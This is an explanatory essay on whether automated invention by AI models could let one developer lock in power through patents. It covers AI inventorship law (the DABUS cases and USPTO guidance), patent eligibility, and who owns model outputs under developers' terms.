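# Could Automated Invention Let One AI Developer Lock In Power Through Intellectual Property?

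## What would it mean to lock in power through patents?

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, in most countries twenty years. Governments grant patents to encourage invention, and in return they require the inventor to publish how the invention works. For most of the patent system's history, each invention took months or years of work, which roughly limited how many patents any one firm could earn. AI systems may now be raising that limit, because they can propose new proteins, laboratory recipes and battery materials in large numbers. Only a few companies build the strongest of these systems.

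Suppose one of those companies had models that could find inventions six months before its rivals' models could. This head start is its invention lead. Six months is a modest lead, but if the company patented what its models found in that time, it might keep rivals from using those inventions for almost two decades after they caught up. Lock-in is power that outlasts the technical lead that produced it. A company that stays on top by continuing to build better models has a lot of power, but it hasn't locked that power in, because its position ends when its models stop being better.

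### What a patent gives its owner

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, but not the right to use it. If one firm patents a battery electrolyte and another patents an additive that makes it last longer, the second firm cannot sell the improved electrolyte without a licence from the first, and the first cannot put in the additive without a licence from the second. Similarly, a patented drug still needs a regulator's approval before anyone can sell it. A developer with ten thousand patents might therefore be able to block many things other firms do, even if it had no product of its own.

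A patent's scope depends on its claims, the numbered sentences that define what others may not make, use or sell. A rival who gets the same result by a method outside the claims does not infringe the patent. A US patent has no force in India, so a firm that wants worldwide protection must apply and pay country by country. Patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after filing, which lets competitors study the invention long before the patent expires. The owner must also find infringers and sue them. The accused firm can argue that the office should never have granted the patent, and courts do cancel patents on that ground.

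Independent invention is generally no defence to patent infringement, which matters a good deal for lock-in. The patent goes to whoever files first, and a rival who later finds the same thing without seeing the application still infringes. Many countries make an exception for someone who was already using the invention before the filing date. So if two developers' models find the same molecule three weeks apart, that gap can determine which developer may sell it for the next twenty years.

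An application has to pass several tests before an office will grant it:

- Eligible subject matter: the invention must be of a kind that patent law covers, which leaves out laws of nature, abstract ideas and pure mathematics.
- Novelty: nobody may have made the invention public already, and everything that is already public counts as "prior art" against it.
- Non-obviousness (inventive step in Europe): the invention must not have been obvious to the "skilled person", an imaginary ordinary practitioner in the field.
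- Usefulness: the invention must have some practical use.
- Adequate description: the application must explain the invention well enough for the skilled person to make and use it.

Trade secrets and copyright offer less protection than patents against a rival who reaches the same result independently. A trade secret needs no application and can last forever, but it protects only against theft and breach of confidence. Anyone who works the secret out independently or by taking the product apart may use it. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman point out in *AI-Generated Inventions* (2023) that secrecy is no help for inventions that competitors can easily reverse-engineer, of which drugs are the standard example. Copyright arises automatically and typically lasts for decades after the author's death, but it covers only the expression, such as the text of a program, so others are free to write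 up the underlying method in their own way.

### Automated invention in late 2026

"AI that invents" can mean several kinds of system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes assistants that work under close human direction, agentic systems that carry out multi-step computational research, self-driving laboratories that choose and run physical experiments in a loop, and full AI Scientists that also form and revise hypotheses. King, who led the work on some of the earliest robot scientists, thinks most current systems still automate a single task.

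OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes a self-driving laboratory in roughly this sense. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a controlled mixture of cellular machinery, without growing living cells, and it is difficult to find a mixture that is both cheap and productive. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. It cut the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier benchmark, and the accompanying preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a 27% gain in protein yield. OpenAI showed this for only one protein, and people still had to handle reagents and improve the protocols.

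A process that beats the state of the art by 40% is the sort of thing firms patent, but according to the trade magazine R&D World, nobody applied for a patent on this one. That may be right, though an application from that period would not normally become public until 2027. A patent might also have been hard to get. Michael Jewett, the Stanford bioengineer whose laboratory had published the earlier benchmark, called GPT-5's recipe "broadly similar" to his own. But GPT-5 had proposed the main cost-saving reagent change before it had access to the laboratory's work.

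The newest case is OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026), in which a general-purpose model, GPT-6.2, used reasoning and ordinary code to design very small proteins meant to bind a chosen target. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding, including at least one for each of the five human target proteins. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, cautions that binding is a long way from a working drug. Specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test, and the hit rate was lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

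GPT-6 did much better when it reworked existing proteins. 凤凰网 reports that 128 of 182 redesigned sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (a small kind of antibody) bound their targets, and that 179 of 272 fragments based on five therapeutic antibodies could still bind. For patents, this second result may matter more than the first. A developer whose variants of a known antibody work two times in three could try to claim many of them, though a rival with a similar model could look for a variant that the claims don't cover.

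In all of these cases, generating candidates takes far less effort than confirming that they work. R&D World describes similar examples. Microsoft's AI screened 32 million candidates to find one promising battery material, and language-model agents at Stanford designed 92 nanobodies, two of which bound better to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Some of the most striking AI results can't be patented because they are mathematics. In January 2026, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro helped disprove Erdős Problem 397, a long-open conjecture.

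### The argument in five premises

The route from inventions like these to lasting power needs five things to be true.

1. One developer has an invention lead over its rivals.
2. The developer can obtain valid patents on what its models invent.
3. The developer owns those patents, and the customers who run its models do not.
4. The resulting portfolio keeps rivals out of something they need.
5. The exclusion outlasts the lead and survives the response of governments and courts.

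The argument fails if any one of these premises is false, so it can be less likely to be true than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about 17%. But the premises are not independent, and at least two of the connections between them work against the developer. First, a thin lead makes patents attractive to a developer but also puts their validity in doubt, because if rivals' models can find the same invention a few weeks later with ordinary methods, a patent examiner has some reason to call it obvious. Second, the more completely a portfolio shut competitors out of an important field, the more reason a government would have to step in.

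Each premise is also a matter of degree. A developer might own the inventions its staff make with its models but none of those its customers make. It might hold valid patents in the United States but few in China. Partial success would leave it with a profitable patent business. Whether that amounts to lock-in depends mostly on whether rivals can reach the same market another way.

### The "mega invention"

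De Rassenfosse and colleagues, two economists and a patent lawyer, give the clearest academic account of how cheap invention could concentrate patent ownership. They imagine an "invention machine" that is expensive to build but then produces patentable inventions on its own, with computing as the only further cost. They therefore suggest treating the machine and everything it invents as a single "mega invention" with high fixed costs and low marginal costs.

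Let *F* be the cost of the machine and *c* the additional cost of each invention it makes. Then *n* inventions cost *F* + *cn* in total, or *F*/*n* + *c* each, so the average cost falls towards *c* as *n* grows. If a hypothetical machine costs a billion dollars, each invention costs ten million dollars plus *c* when it makes a hundred of them, and ten thousand dollars plus *c* when it makes a hundred thousand.

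If each of those inventions can be patented separately, the owner's protection grows in proportion to the number of inventions the machine produces. De Rassenfosse and colleagues see some appeal in this, because better machines would earn larger rewards. But the machine keeps running after the valuable inventions run out, and eventually produces large numbers that are worth very little. Patenting these is worthwhile only for the market power that a bigger portfolio brings. A firm with human researchers usually stops well before that point, because each extra invention is expensive. The owner of a machine has much less reason to stop, though patent offices and lawyers still charge for each application.

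The paper concludes that owners of invention machines could amass vast patent portfolios, "possibly" gaining a strategic advantage over rivals, but that these inventions might instead add so much to the prior art that patents in a field would become very hard to get.

The model carries less of the five-premise argument than it might seem to, because it assumes some of it. It takes for granted that the machine's inventions would pass the usual tests and that the law would allow patents on them, whereas US law, for one, still requires a human inventor. It also has the same firm controlling both the machine and the inventions, while the leading AI developers sell access to their models to millions of other people. What it does support, and I think convincingly

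, is the step from cheap invention to a very large portfolio.

Even that step depends on how close to zero the marginal cost is. Ginkgo's robots had to run 36,000 reactions to improve one recipe, and about nine in ten of GPT-6.2's new binding proteins failed in the laboratory. Bringing an invention to market adds further costs, such as development, scaling up production and, for drugs, safety trials. De Rassenfosse and colleagues treat these commercialisation costs as separate from the cost of inventing, and they do not expect the machine to remove them. Their historical example is the US government, which before 1980 kept the rights to inventions it had funded and licensed them only non-exclusively. Firms had taken licences on fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25–30% of the federal patents for which companies kept title. De Rassenfosse and colleagues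 use this to argue that firms need exclusive rights before they will invest in a product. It also shows that a very large stock of patents can go mostly unused, although the government was not trying to exclude anyone.

In a short June 2026 paper, *Patents after the Invention Machine*, de Rassenfosse argues that the main problem is the collapse in the marginal cost of generating "candidate inventions", which the long debate over whether a machine can be an inventor has missed. The word "candidate" fits the laboratory results better than the zero-cost inventions of 2023 did. When candidates are cheap, patents risk becoming windfalls because they grant broad exclusive rights over things that would have appeared anyway. De Rassenfosse makes an exception for industries such as pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where turning an idea into a product remains expensive and firms may still need the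 incentive.

The years in which a patent gives its holder a windfall are largely the same years in which it locks rivals out. If rivals would have found an invention six months later, the public gets the idea six months earlier and in return accepts up to twenty years of exclusion. The remaining nineteen and a half years produce no extra invention. Profits from those years may still pay for a clinical trial, which is why the exception for drugs is serious.

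### How much power is at stake

"Keeping rivals out" can describe very different amounts of power. The smallest is market power in one product, such as the ability to charge more than a competitive price for a particular medicine. Patents routinely create this kind of power, by design. Dominating an industry is much harder, because a patent owner must cover every workable route to the product, or enough of them that nobody else can compete. Political power is different in kind. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power in general as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". A monopoly on one drug gives its owner very little power of that sort over a government.

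Writers who worry about AI and extreme concentrations of power have said almost nothing about patents. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three dynamics: AI-assisted power grabs, economic forces, and interference with people's ability to understand events and coordinate. Under economic forces, it considers governments coming to depend on AI companies for revenue, a company or country outgrowing the rest of the world, and someone being the first to claim resources in space, but not patents.

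Patents are also missing from the mechanisms that Stead and Hobbs give for "structural entrenchment", their term for lock-in. The closest is technological dependency, in which a society relies on certain AI systems because the alternatives have disappeared. A patent could in principle remove those alternatives by law. Another mechanism, "entrenched superiority", is a self-reinforcing lead in capabilities. Patents would instead matter when rivals have caught up technically but are legally barred from selling what they can make.

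A plausible reason for this silence is that patents work only while courts enforce them. A company strong enough to defy the courts would have little use for patents, and a company that needs the courts is subject to legislatures that can change patent law. Patents therefore look more like a way to get rich under existing institutions than a way to overpower them. But 80,000 Hours argues that concentrated wealth makes political influence easier to obtain, and a developer with a large income from patents would have an obvious reason to use that influence to defend the laws its income depends on.

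## Can an invention made by an AI be patented?

A developer can use patents to keep rivals out only if it can obtain them and defend them in court. Nearly every patent office requires applicants to name an inventor, and nearly every court that has considered the question has ruled that the inventor must be human. How much this hinders a developer depends on how little a person can do and still count as the inventor. An invention is AI-assisted if a person conceived it using an AI system as a tool, and AI-generated if its substance came from the system with little or no human thought. AI-assisted inventions are patentable on the same terms as any others. The disputes are over AI-generated inventions and over which category a particular invention falls into.

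### The DABUS cases

Most of the case law comes from patent applications by Stephen Thaler, an American technologist who built an AI system called DABUS. From 2018 he applied in many countries for patents on a food container with an unusual shape and a flashing beacon for attracting attention, naming DABUS as the inventor of both. In the United States he also submitted the inventor's sworn statement on DABUS's behalf, along with a document transferring the machine's supposed rights to himself.

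The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) treated the applications as incomplete, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, agreed. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, Judge Stark (2022) based the decision on the wording of the Patent Act. The Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter, and the Supreme Court takes that word to mean a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. Its oath requirement also refers to the inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself". Thaler argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure, but Stark dismissed this as speculative. He left open whether people can patent what they invent with AI assistance. Because the court was interpreting a statute, Congress could change the rule by passing an ordinary law.

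The UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). More importantly for AI developers, it also rejected Thaler's argument that owning DABUS entitled him to whatever it invented, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The court held that this doctrine applies to physical property, which an invention is not. An applicant for a British patent must either be the inventor or trace their right back to one, so owning a model gives a company no right to patent what the model produces.

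The British ruling did not stop a person who used AI as a "highly sophisticated tool" from claiming to be the inventor, according to JD Supra's *UK Supreme Court Rules Against AI Inventorship of Patents*. Thaler later tried to name himself as the inventor in a divisional application (one split from an earlier application, whose filing date it can keep). The UK office refused because he had spent years insisting that DABUS was the inventor. The High Court upheld the refusal, according to Pinsent Masons' *High Court rejects new bid over Thaler's AI invention patent*.

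Most other authorities also rejected DABUS as an inventor. The European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal ruled in December 2021 that an inventor must have legal capacity, which a machine lacks. Thaler had filed a divisional application the day before, and the office was still examining it when *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) reviewed the cases. Canada's patent commissioner refused the food container application in 2025. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled against Thaler in January 2025 and left any change to the legislature. Australia's Federal Court accepted an AI inventor in 2021 but reversed itself on appeal a year later (Jones Day, *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI*, 2022), and the country's highest court then ended the application. The American case ended in April 2023, when the US Supreme Court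 declined to hear it.

Germany and Switzerland were more accommodating. The German Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that only a human can be the inventor, but it let Thaler name himself and add that he had directed DABUS to generate the invention. According to Shchetynin and colleagues, the court held that a human contribution is enough if it significantly influenced the result, and saw no need to decide what type of contribution is required. It also reasoned that no AI system works entirely without human input. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled similarly in 2025, refusing to register DABUS as the inventor but allowing Thaler to be registered instead.

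In 2021, South Africa granted a patent that named DABUS as the inventor. This is weaker support for AI inventors than it sounds, because the South African patent office checks only whether the forms are in order, so it never decided whether a machine can invent.

The leading rulings did not test whether DABUS had invented anything. Thaler said he had contributed nothing to the conception of the inventions, and the US and UK offices accepted that statement as true. A company that wants a patent would be unlikely to volunteer it. The cases therefore show what happens when an applicant insists that no human was the inventor, but they barely address the more common situation, in which a scientist uses a model and lists themselves as the inventor.

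### What a person has to conceive

Under US law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. Courts define conception as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. A goal or a research plan is too vague to qualify.

An inventor does not have to know that the idea will work. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), the Federal Circuit held that Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had conceived the use of the drug AZT against HIV before anyone knew whether it would help patients. Later confirming the drug's antiviral activity did not make government researchers inventors. Conception therefore depends on who supplied the specific solution, even if someone else did most of the work of proving it.

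The USPTO has tried two ways of applying this to AI. Its guidance of February 2024 borrowed a test for deciding which of several human collaborators count as joint inventors, from the 1998 case *Pannu v. Iolab*. To pass, a person must:

- contribute in a significant way to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention (reduction to practice means making it work);
- make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" compared with the whole invention; and
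- do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

The office applied these factors to a person working with an AI system, roughly as though the system were a colleague, and asked whether the person's contribution was significant. Posing a problem, recognising a good answer from the system, or owning or supervising the system was not enough alone. Designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be enough. So could building an essential component from which the invention came, which meant that a model's developer might be a co-inventor. The office conceded that there was no bright-line test.

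In November 2025 the office withdrew all of this. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) classifies AI systems as instruments, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database. Because a machine cannot be a joint inventor, the *Pannu* factors don't apply when one person works with AI, though they still apply among human collaborators. The only test for that person is whether they conceived the invention under the ordinary definition. The office relies on older cases that let inventors "use the services, ideas, and aid of others" without sharing the credit. It also generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, and it instructs examiners to reject applications that list an AI as an inventor.

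For a lone researcher using a model, the 2025 standard is stricter on paper than the earlier guidance. The researcher previously had to contribute a significant share of the conception, but now must contribute all of it, because there is no other inventor to supply the rest. Getting an application past the patent office has still become easier, because the office has less reason to ask who conceived the invention.

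Neither version of the guidance binds the courts. It tells examiners how to handle applications, but judges interpret the Patent Act for themselves and have decided very little about AI beyond DABUS. Even if an examiner approves a patent under the tool theory, a judge who takes conception literally could still invalidate it years later.

### Five hundred compounds

Suppose a chemist asks a model for small molecules that block a certain enzyme, and the model proposes 500 structures. The chemist picks three that look easy to make, synthesises them and finds that one works well. The chemist's employer wants to patent that molecule.

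The chemist set the goal, chose the three and showed that one of them worked, but the model produced the structure the company wants to claim.

Under the 2024 approach, the chemist's claim to be an inventor is doubtful. Neither stating the goal nor spotting a promising output counts as a significant contribution. The chemist's best argument rests on the experiment. The guidance allowed that running a successful experiment on an AI system's output could sometimes be a significant contribution, because in an unpredictable field such as chemistry, conception may not be complete until an experiment succeeds.

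The 2025 approach can give either answer. On a strict reading, the structure was already definite when it appeared on the screen, and the chemist had only a research plan until then, so no human conceived the molecule and nobody can patent it. On a generous reading, a list of 500 untested structures isn't an invention, and the chemist conceived one by choosing a particular molecule for a particular use.

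Older disputes between human chemists offer some support to each reading. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), a US appeals court credited the person who first devised a structure over the person who screened it and confirmed that it was active. But in *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), the patent office's appeal board found that nobody had previously conceived the active compound, and it credited the researcher who picked it out from several. *Bergendahl* fits better if a model is only a tool, because a tool cannot conceive anything, so nobody conceived the compound before the chemist did. But if reading a structure off a screen counts as forming the idea in one's own mind, almost any attentive user meets the conception requirement.

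Small changes to the story matter a lot:

| What the chemist did | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Named the enzyme, then picked and tested three outputs | Doubtful | Depends on the reading of "conception" |
| Also specified the binding site and the core of the molecule | Probably an inventor | Unclear, since the model completed the structure |
| Redesigned part of the best molecule | Inventor of the redesigned molecule | Inventor of the redesigned molecule |

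Patent lawyers now advise the approach in the last row. According to a client note by the law firm Fox Rothschild, substantively refining an AI's proposal or choosing features that go into the claims could be enough to make a person an inventor, but testing what the AI fully conceived probably isn't. If the application for the refined version also describes the model's original molecule, however, publication puts that molecule into the prior art, and rivals can use it unless another patent covers it.

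### How much the rule filters out

Patent offices do little to check inventorship when an applicant names a human. The European Patent Office checks that the named inventor is a natural person, but not that the person invented anything. Most countries do not require applicants to explain how an invention came about. The usual safeguard is that a real inventor left off the application will object, but Shchetynin and colleagues note that an AI system cannot do this.

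A leading AI developer could probably afford to comply honestly, by having a scientist make a real contribution to each invention. If each contribution took ten hours, ten thousand inventions would take 100,000 hours, or about fifty people working for a year. That would be a small expense for the developer but a noticeable one for a university laboratory, so a rule that requires some human work on every invention could favour firms that can afford the staff.

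The argument for taking the rule more seriously is that inventorship can be tested in court. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. A defendant in an infringement suit could ask for the prompts, the model's outputs and the laboratory records, then ask the named inventor which part of the claimed molecule they had thought of. Automated invention may leave a better record of who contributed what than human collaboration does, since the software can log each step.

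A recent case shows how failing to name an inventor can hurt a patent owner. Fortress Iron owned two patents on vertical cable railing panels and sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, for infringement. During the lawsuit, Digger identified two people who had contributed to the invention but were not named on the patents. Fortress accepted that it should have named them, but it could not find one of them, Hua-Ping Huang, who had contributed while working for a Chinese company.

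US law lets a court correct a patent's list of inventors, but only after notice and a hearing for all "parties concerned". Fortress argued that Huang was not such a party because Huang had no remaining financial interest in the patents. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit disagreed. According to Steptoe's *Federal Circuit Holds AIA Patents Invalid for Incorrect Inventorship*, the court held that every inventor is a party concerned and that a valid patent must name all of its inventors. The court found the patents invalid because nobody could notify Huang, which meant the list could not be corrected. It also confirmed that incorrect inventorship remained a defence after Congress repealed one older provision on inventorship in 2011.

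Fortress Iron has since found Huang. Its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed in May, asked the court to reconsider and reported that the company had applied to the patent office to add Huang's name, which the office had not yet done. The company also complained that the ruling gives every contributor a "kill switch" over a patent, even after they have signed away their rights. This is the losing side's argument, and the court did not describe its decision that way.

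None of this involved AI, but *Who Invented That?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, asks what would happen if a patent named a human inventor and discovery in a lawsuit then revealed that an AI had conceived the whole invention. Fortress could have saved its patents by finding Huang in time, but this patent apparently could not be corrected, because there would be no lawful inventor to name instead. The firm advises defendants to look for this problem and suggests that companies audit their existing patents.

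That conclusion seems right for an invention that no human conceived. It is less certain when a person conceived part of a claim and a model supplied the rest. A challenger could argue that the patent omits a contributor whom nobody can lawfully add, as in *Fortress Iron*. The owner could answer that the law requires a patent to name every individual who invented, and a model isn't an individual, so the list is complete. The challenger would then do better to argue that the human never had the complete idea. No court has settled this point, and the USPTO's comparison of AI to laboratory equipment doesn't settle it either.

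Such a challenge also has limits. The challenger must prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. A court examines only the patents that someone asserts or challenges, which may be a handful out of thousands. The tactic is also much less useful outside the United States. In Britain, for example, only someone with a better claim to the invention can seek to revoke a patent on the ground that the wrong party owns it, which rules out ordinary competitors.

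This suggests that the human-inventor rule would most hurt a developer that let an AI invent without supervision and named employees as the inventors. Knowingly naming a false inventor could also make a US patent unenforceable, whether or not it is valid. A developer that had its scientists redesign the valuable molecules, and kept good notes, would face much less risk. The rule might therefore reduce the number of patents that survive a challenge but leave most of the important ones in force.

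### Test cases and a change in the law

Courts could take years to work out how much human contribution is enough. Shchetynin and colleagues propose speeding this up with deliberate test cases. Companies, universities or public bodies would create a series of inventions with different amounts of human input, apply for patents in several countries, disclose exactly who or what did each part, and appeal any refusals.

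In the strict version of the experiment, a function φ assigns each invention a human share between 0 and 1. The experimenters line up *N* inventions from φ = 0, with no human contribution, to φ = 1, with no AI contribution. If patent offices behave consistently, they will refuse every invention before some invention *M* and grant patents on *M* and every invention after it. φ(*M*) is then the minimum human share the law requires. A broader version would instead vary the technology and the type of AI tool, but would be somewhat less precise.

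An August 2024 survey of 23 patent professionals, academics and AI experts tested the idea. When a person asked ChatGPT to design a compact folding bicycle, 69% of respondents disagreed that this person was the inventor. After the person asked for specific edits, only 35% disagreed, though no more than 30% agreed. In another case, a researcher used AI to simulate an existing air-disinfection device and chose which parameters to vary, and 65% thought the researcher qualified as the inventor.

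These percentages are very rough because there were only 23 respondents, but they point to a problem with the strict version. Respondents seemed to care about the kind of work the human did as well as the amount, and a single number between 0 and 1 can't capture both. Courts also ask whether a human conceived what each claim covers, not what share of the work the human did. The broader version looks more useful for these reasons. Full disclosure is the most valuable part of the plan, because it would force an examiner to address a question that the 2025 presumption otherwise lets the office avoid.

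Some American patent lawyers want to drop the requirement that an inventor be human. A proposal from the summer of 2026 would have Congress replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definition of an inventor, repeal the inventor's oath requirement, and let the legal or equitable owner of an invention apply without naming an inventor. Supporters worry that drug companies will otherwise hold patents with hidden defects that can't be fixed, and will respond by keeping discoveries secret or investing less. These concerns are reasonable for a medicine that needs years of expensive trials. But the same change would let the owner of an AI that invents file for patents on everything it produced, without involving a scientist in each invention. Anyone who thinks concentration of power is the bigger danger therefore has a reason to oppose the change. Other proposals would deny or limit patents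 on AI output.

### What patents do not cover

Naming a human inventor does not make a discovery patentable if it is ineligible subject matter, such as a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. US law treats mathematics as an abstract idea, and European law excludes mathematical methods "as such".

US courts apply a two-step test from two Supreme Court cases, *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) and *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). They first ask whether a claim is directed to one of the excluded categories. If it is, they ask whether the rest of the claim adds an "inventive concept" that makes it more than a claim to the idea itself. The patents in *Alice* covered using a computer as an intermediary to reduce the risk that one side of a financial deal would fail to pay. The Supreme Court found the claims ineligible because they only applied an old business idea on an ordinary computer.

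A developer whose model settles a mathematical question first, as with Erdős Problem 397, may gain prestige and a short head start in using the result, but it cannot stop others from using it too. The same is true of a newly discovered law of physics or an algorithm in the abstract.

Applications of mathematics can be patented, however. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a process for curing rubber that used a well-known equation to calculate when to open the mould. The RSA encryption method is built on number theory, and MIT held a US patent on it from 1983 to 2000. So a developer could not own a mathematical breakthrough, but it might patent the first few commercial uses, and an invention lead would give it a good chance of finding those uses first.

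US law is currently fairly strict about patents on AI methods themselves. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (April 2025), the Federal Circuit considered patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television programmes. It held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is ineligible unless the claims also improve the machine learning. The law firm Quinn Emanuel sees some tension between this ruling and the USPTO's later guidance on eligibility. According to Crouch (2025) on the patent law blog Patently-O, USPTO director John Squires has argued that courts misread *Alice* and *Mayo* and should treat them as narrow restatements of older cases. Those cases include *Diehr* and *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), in which the Supreme Court allowed a patent on an engineered bacterium.

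Under *Chakrabarty*, a protein that does not occur in nature, such as one of GPT-6.2's new binders, is eligible for a patent in principle. So are new battery materials and manufacturing processes. The exclusions keep basic knowledge open to everyone, but most of what a company could sell, or stop a rival from selling, remains eligible.

Congress has considered widening that reach. Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons reintroduced the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA) in May 2025. It would replace the exceptions that judges have created with a shorter list in the statute. A mathematical formula on its own would stay ineligible, so a developer still couldn't patent a theorem, but many software and diagnostic inventions that now fail the *Alice* test could qualify. In its advice for 2026, the lawyers' directory Global Law Experts treats reform as a possibility and tells applicants to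 work under the existing test. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it without Tillis, who did not run for re-election.

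## Who owns what the models invent, and do AI developers rely on patents?

If a person did enough to count as the inventor, the right to the patent belongs first to that person and usually passes to their employer. When a drug company's chemist conceives a molecule with help from an OpenAI model, the patent rights would therefore usually go to the drug company. OpenAI gets none unless a contract grants them, and the standard contracts don't. An AI developer that wanted the patents would have to do the inventing itself, negotiate special terms, or own the company that does the inventing.

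### Who owns the output

Under OpenAI's services agreement for businesses, the customer "owns all Output", and OpenAI "hereby assigns" to the customer any rights it might have in that output. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same clause in July 2026. The terms for consumers outside the United States, which OpenAI updated in March, use almost the same words. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), dated 13 November, set rules for each product and don't give OpenAI a share of customers' discoveries. They do make an exception for the spoken replies in ChatGPT's voice mode. This exception doesn't concern inventions, but OpenAI could make one for another category of output just as easily.

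Anthropic's terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, assign to the user all of Anthropic's rights in outputs, "if any", provided that the user complies with the terms. In its terms for the Gemini API, Google promises not to claim ownership of what the service generates, but reserves the right to generate the same or similar content for other people.

The words "if any" matter because the developer usually has no rights to assign. Nobody at Anthropic conceived the customer's molecule, and a model can't own anything, so a customer who broke Anthropic's rules and lost the assignment would probably lose very little.

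Owning an output also gives a customer much less than owning a patent. ConductAtlas notes that under OpenAI's agreement outputs may not be unique, so two customers with similar questions could receive the same molecule. Each would own its copy of the answer, but the first to file for a patent could stop the other from selling the drug. OpenAI promises to cover its business customers' costs if someone sues them because an output infringes intellectual property. The promise doesn't apply if the customer modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere. Because a molecule has to be manufactured before anyone can sell it, OpenAI could argue that this exception covers most physical products.

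Developers offer these terms because of competition as much as generosity. A developer that demanded a share of every discovery would lose customers to rivals that had similarly good models and demanded nothing. A developer with a long lead in invention could more easily demand a share.

### Could a model's makers be joint inventors?

In principle, a developer could own part of a customer's patent without any contract, if its engineers counted as joint inventors. IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* gives the example of a team at a technology company that builds a model specifically to design better battery materials, and chooses the training data and optimisation criteria with that goal in mind. A university scientist who had no part in building the model runs it, finds an excellent compound among the suggestions and patents it. Arguably, part of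 the idea had already formed in the engineers' minds, which could make them joint inventors. The article accepts that the makers of a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT have no such claim, because the model is more like a textbook or a microscope than a colleague.

IPWatchdog relied on the US patent office's 2024 guidance, under which someone who trained a system to solve one particular problem might be an inventor. The office has since withdrawn that guidance. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because the engineers are human and the older test for human collaborators still applies.

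There are good objections. One reader of the article replied that building an AI system doesn't involve the informed human guidance the argument needs, and that it is the user who steers a model towards a particular answer. US courts also require some joint behaviour between joint inventors. In *Kimberly-Clark v. Procter & Gamble* (1992), the Federal Circuit's examples included working under common direction and one inventor building on another's report. An engineer who has never heard of the scientist may not meet even that modest requirement, though a court might treat the model as something like the report.

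The standard contracts make this question less important for ownership. If an OpenAI engineer were a joint inventor, the engineer's share would normally pass to OpenAI under an employment contract and then to the customer under the output clause. The clause's wording, "hereby assigns", helps the customer. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), Stanford failed to establish sole ownership of patents on an HIV test partly because its researcher had only agreed to assign future inventions to the university. The researcher then signed a contract with a biotechnology company that used the words "do hereby assign", and the company's claim prevailed. No court seems to have decided whether rights in "Output" include patent rights in whatever the output describes, but the natural reading is that they do.

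Joint inventorship is therefore more of a risk to customers than an opportunity for developers. A patent that omits an engineer who should be named as an inventor has the same defect that invalidated Fortress Iron's railing patents. The customer could usually correct the list of inventors, but would first have to work out which of the model's many builders had contributed what.

Even a developer that became a co-owner would gain little power to stop others from using the invention. In the United States, each co-owner of a patent may use the invention and license it to others without the other owner's permission, unless the owners have agreed otherwise. The developer could license the drug to the customer's competitors, but it couldn't stop the customer from selling it.

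### OpenAI's talk of royalties

In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the company might want more than subscription fees. Friar (2026) wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that as AI moves into drug discovery and energy, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." According to The Information, Friar said at a panel in Davos that OpenAI could, for instance, take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology. On OpenAI's podcast, Friar also described a licensing model in which the company would receive part of the sales of drugs that its AI had helped develop.

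Many people took this to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of its users' discoveries. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied this. Weil said that large organisations had shown interest in licensing or IP-based partnerships, but that OpenAI had no such arrangements yet. He added that any future deal would be negotiated separately with a company and would not affect individual users.

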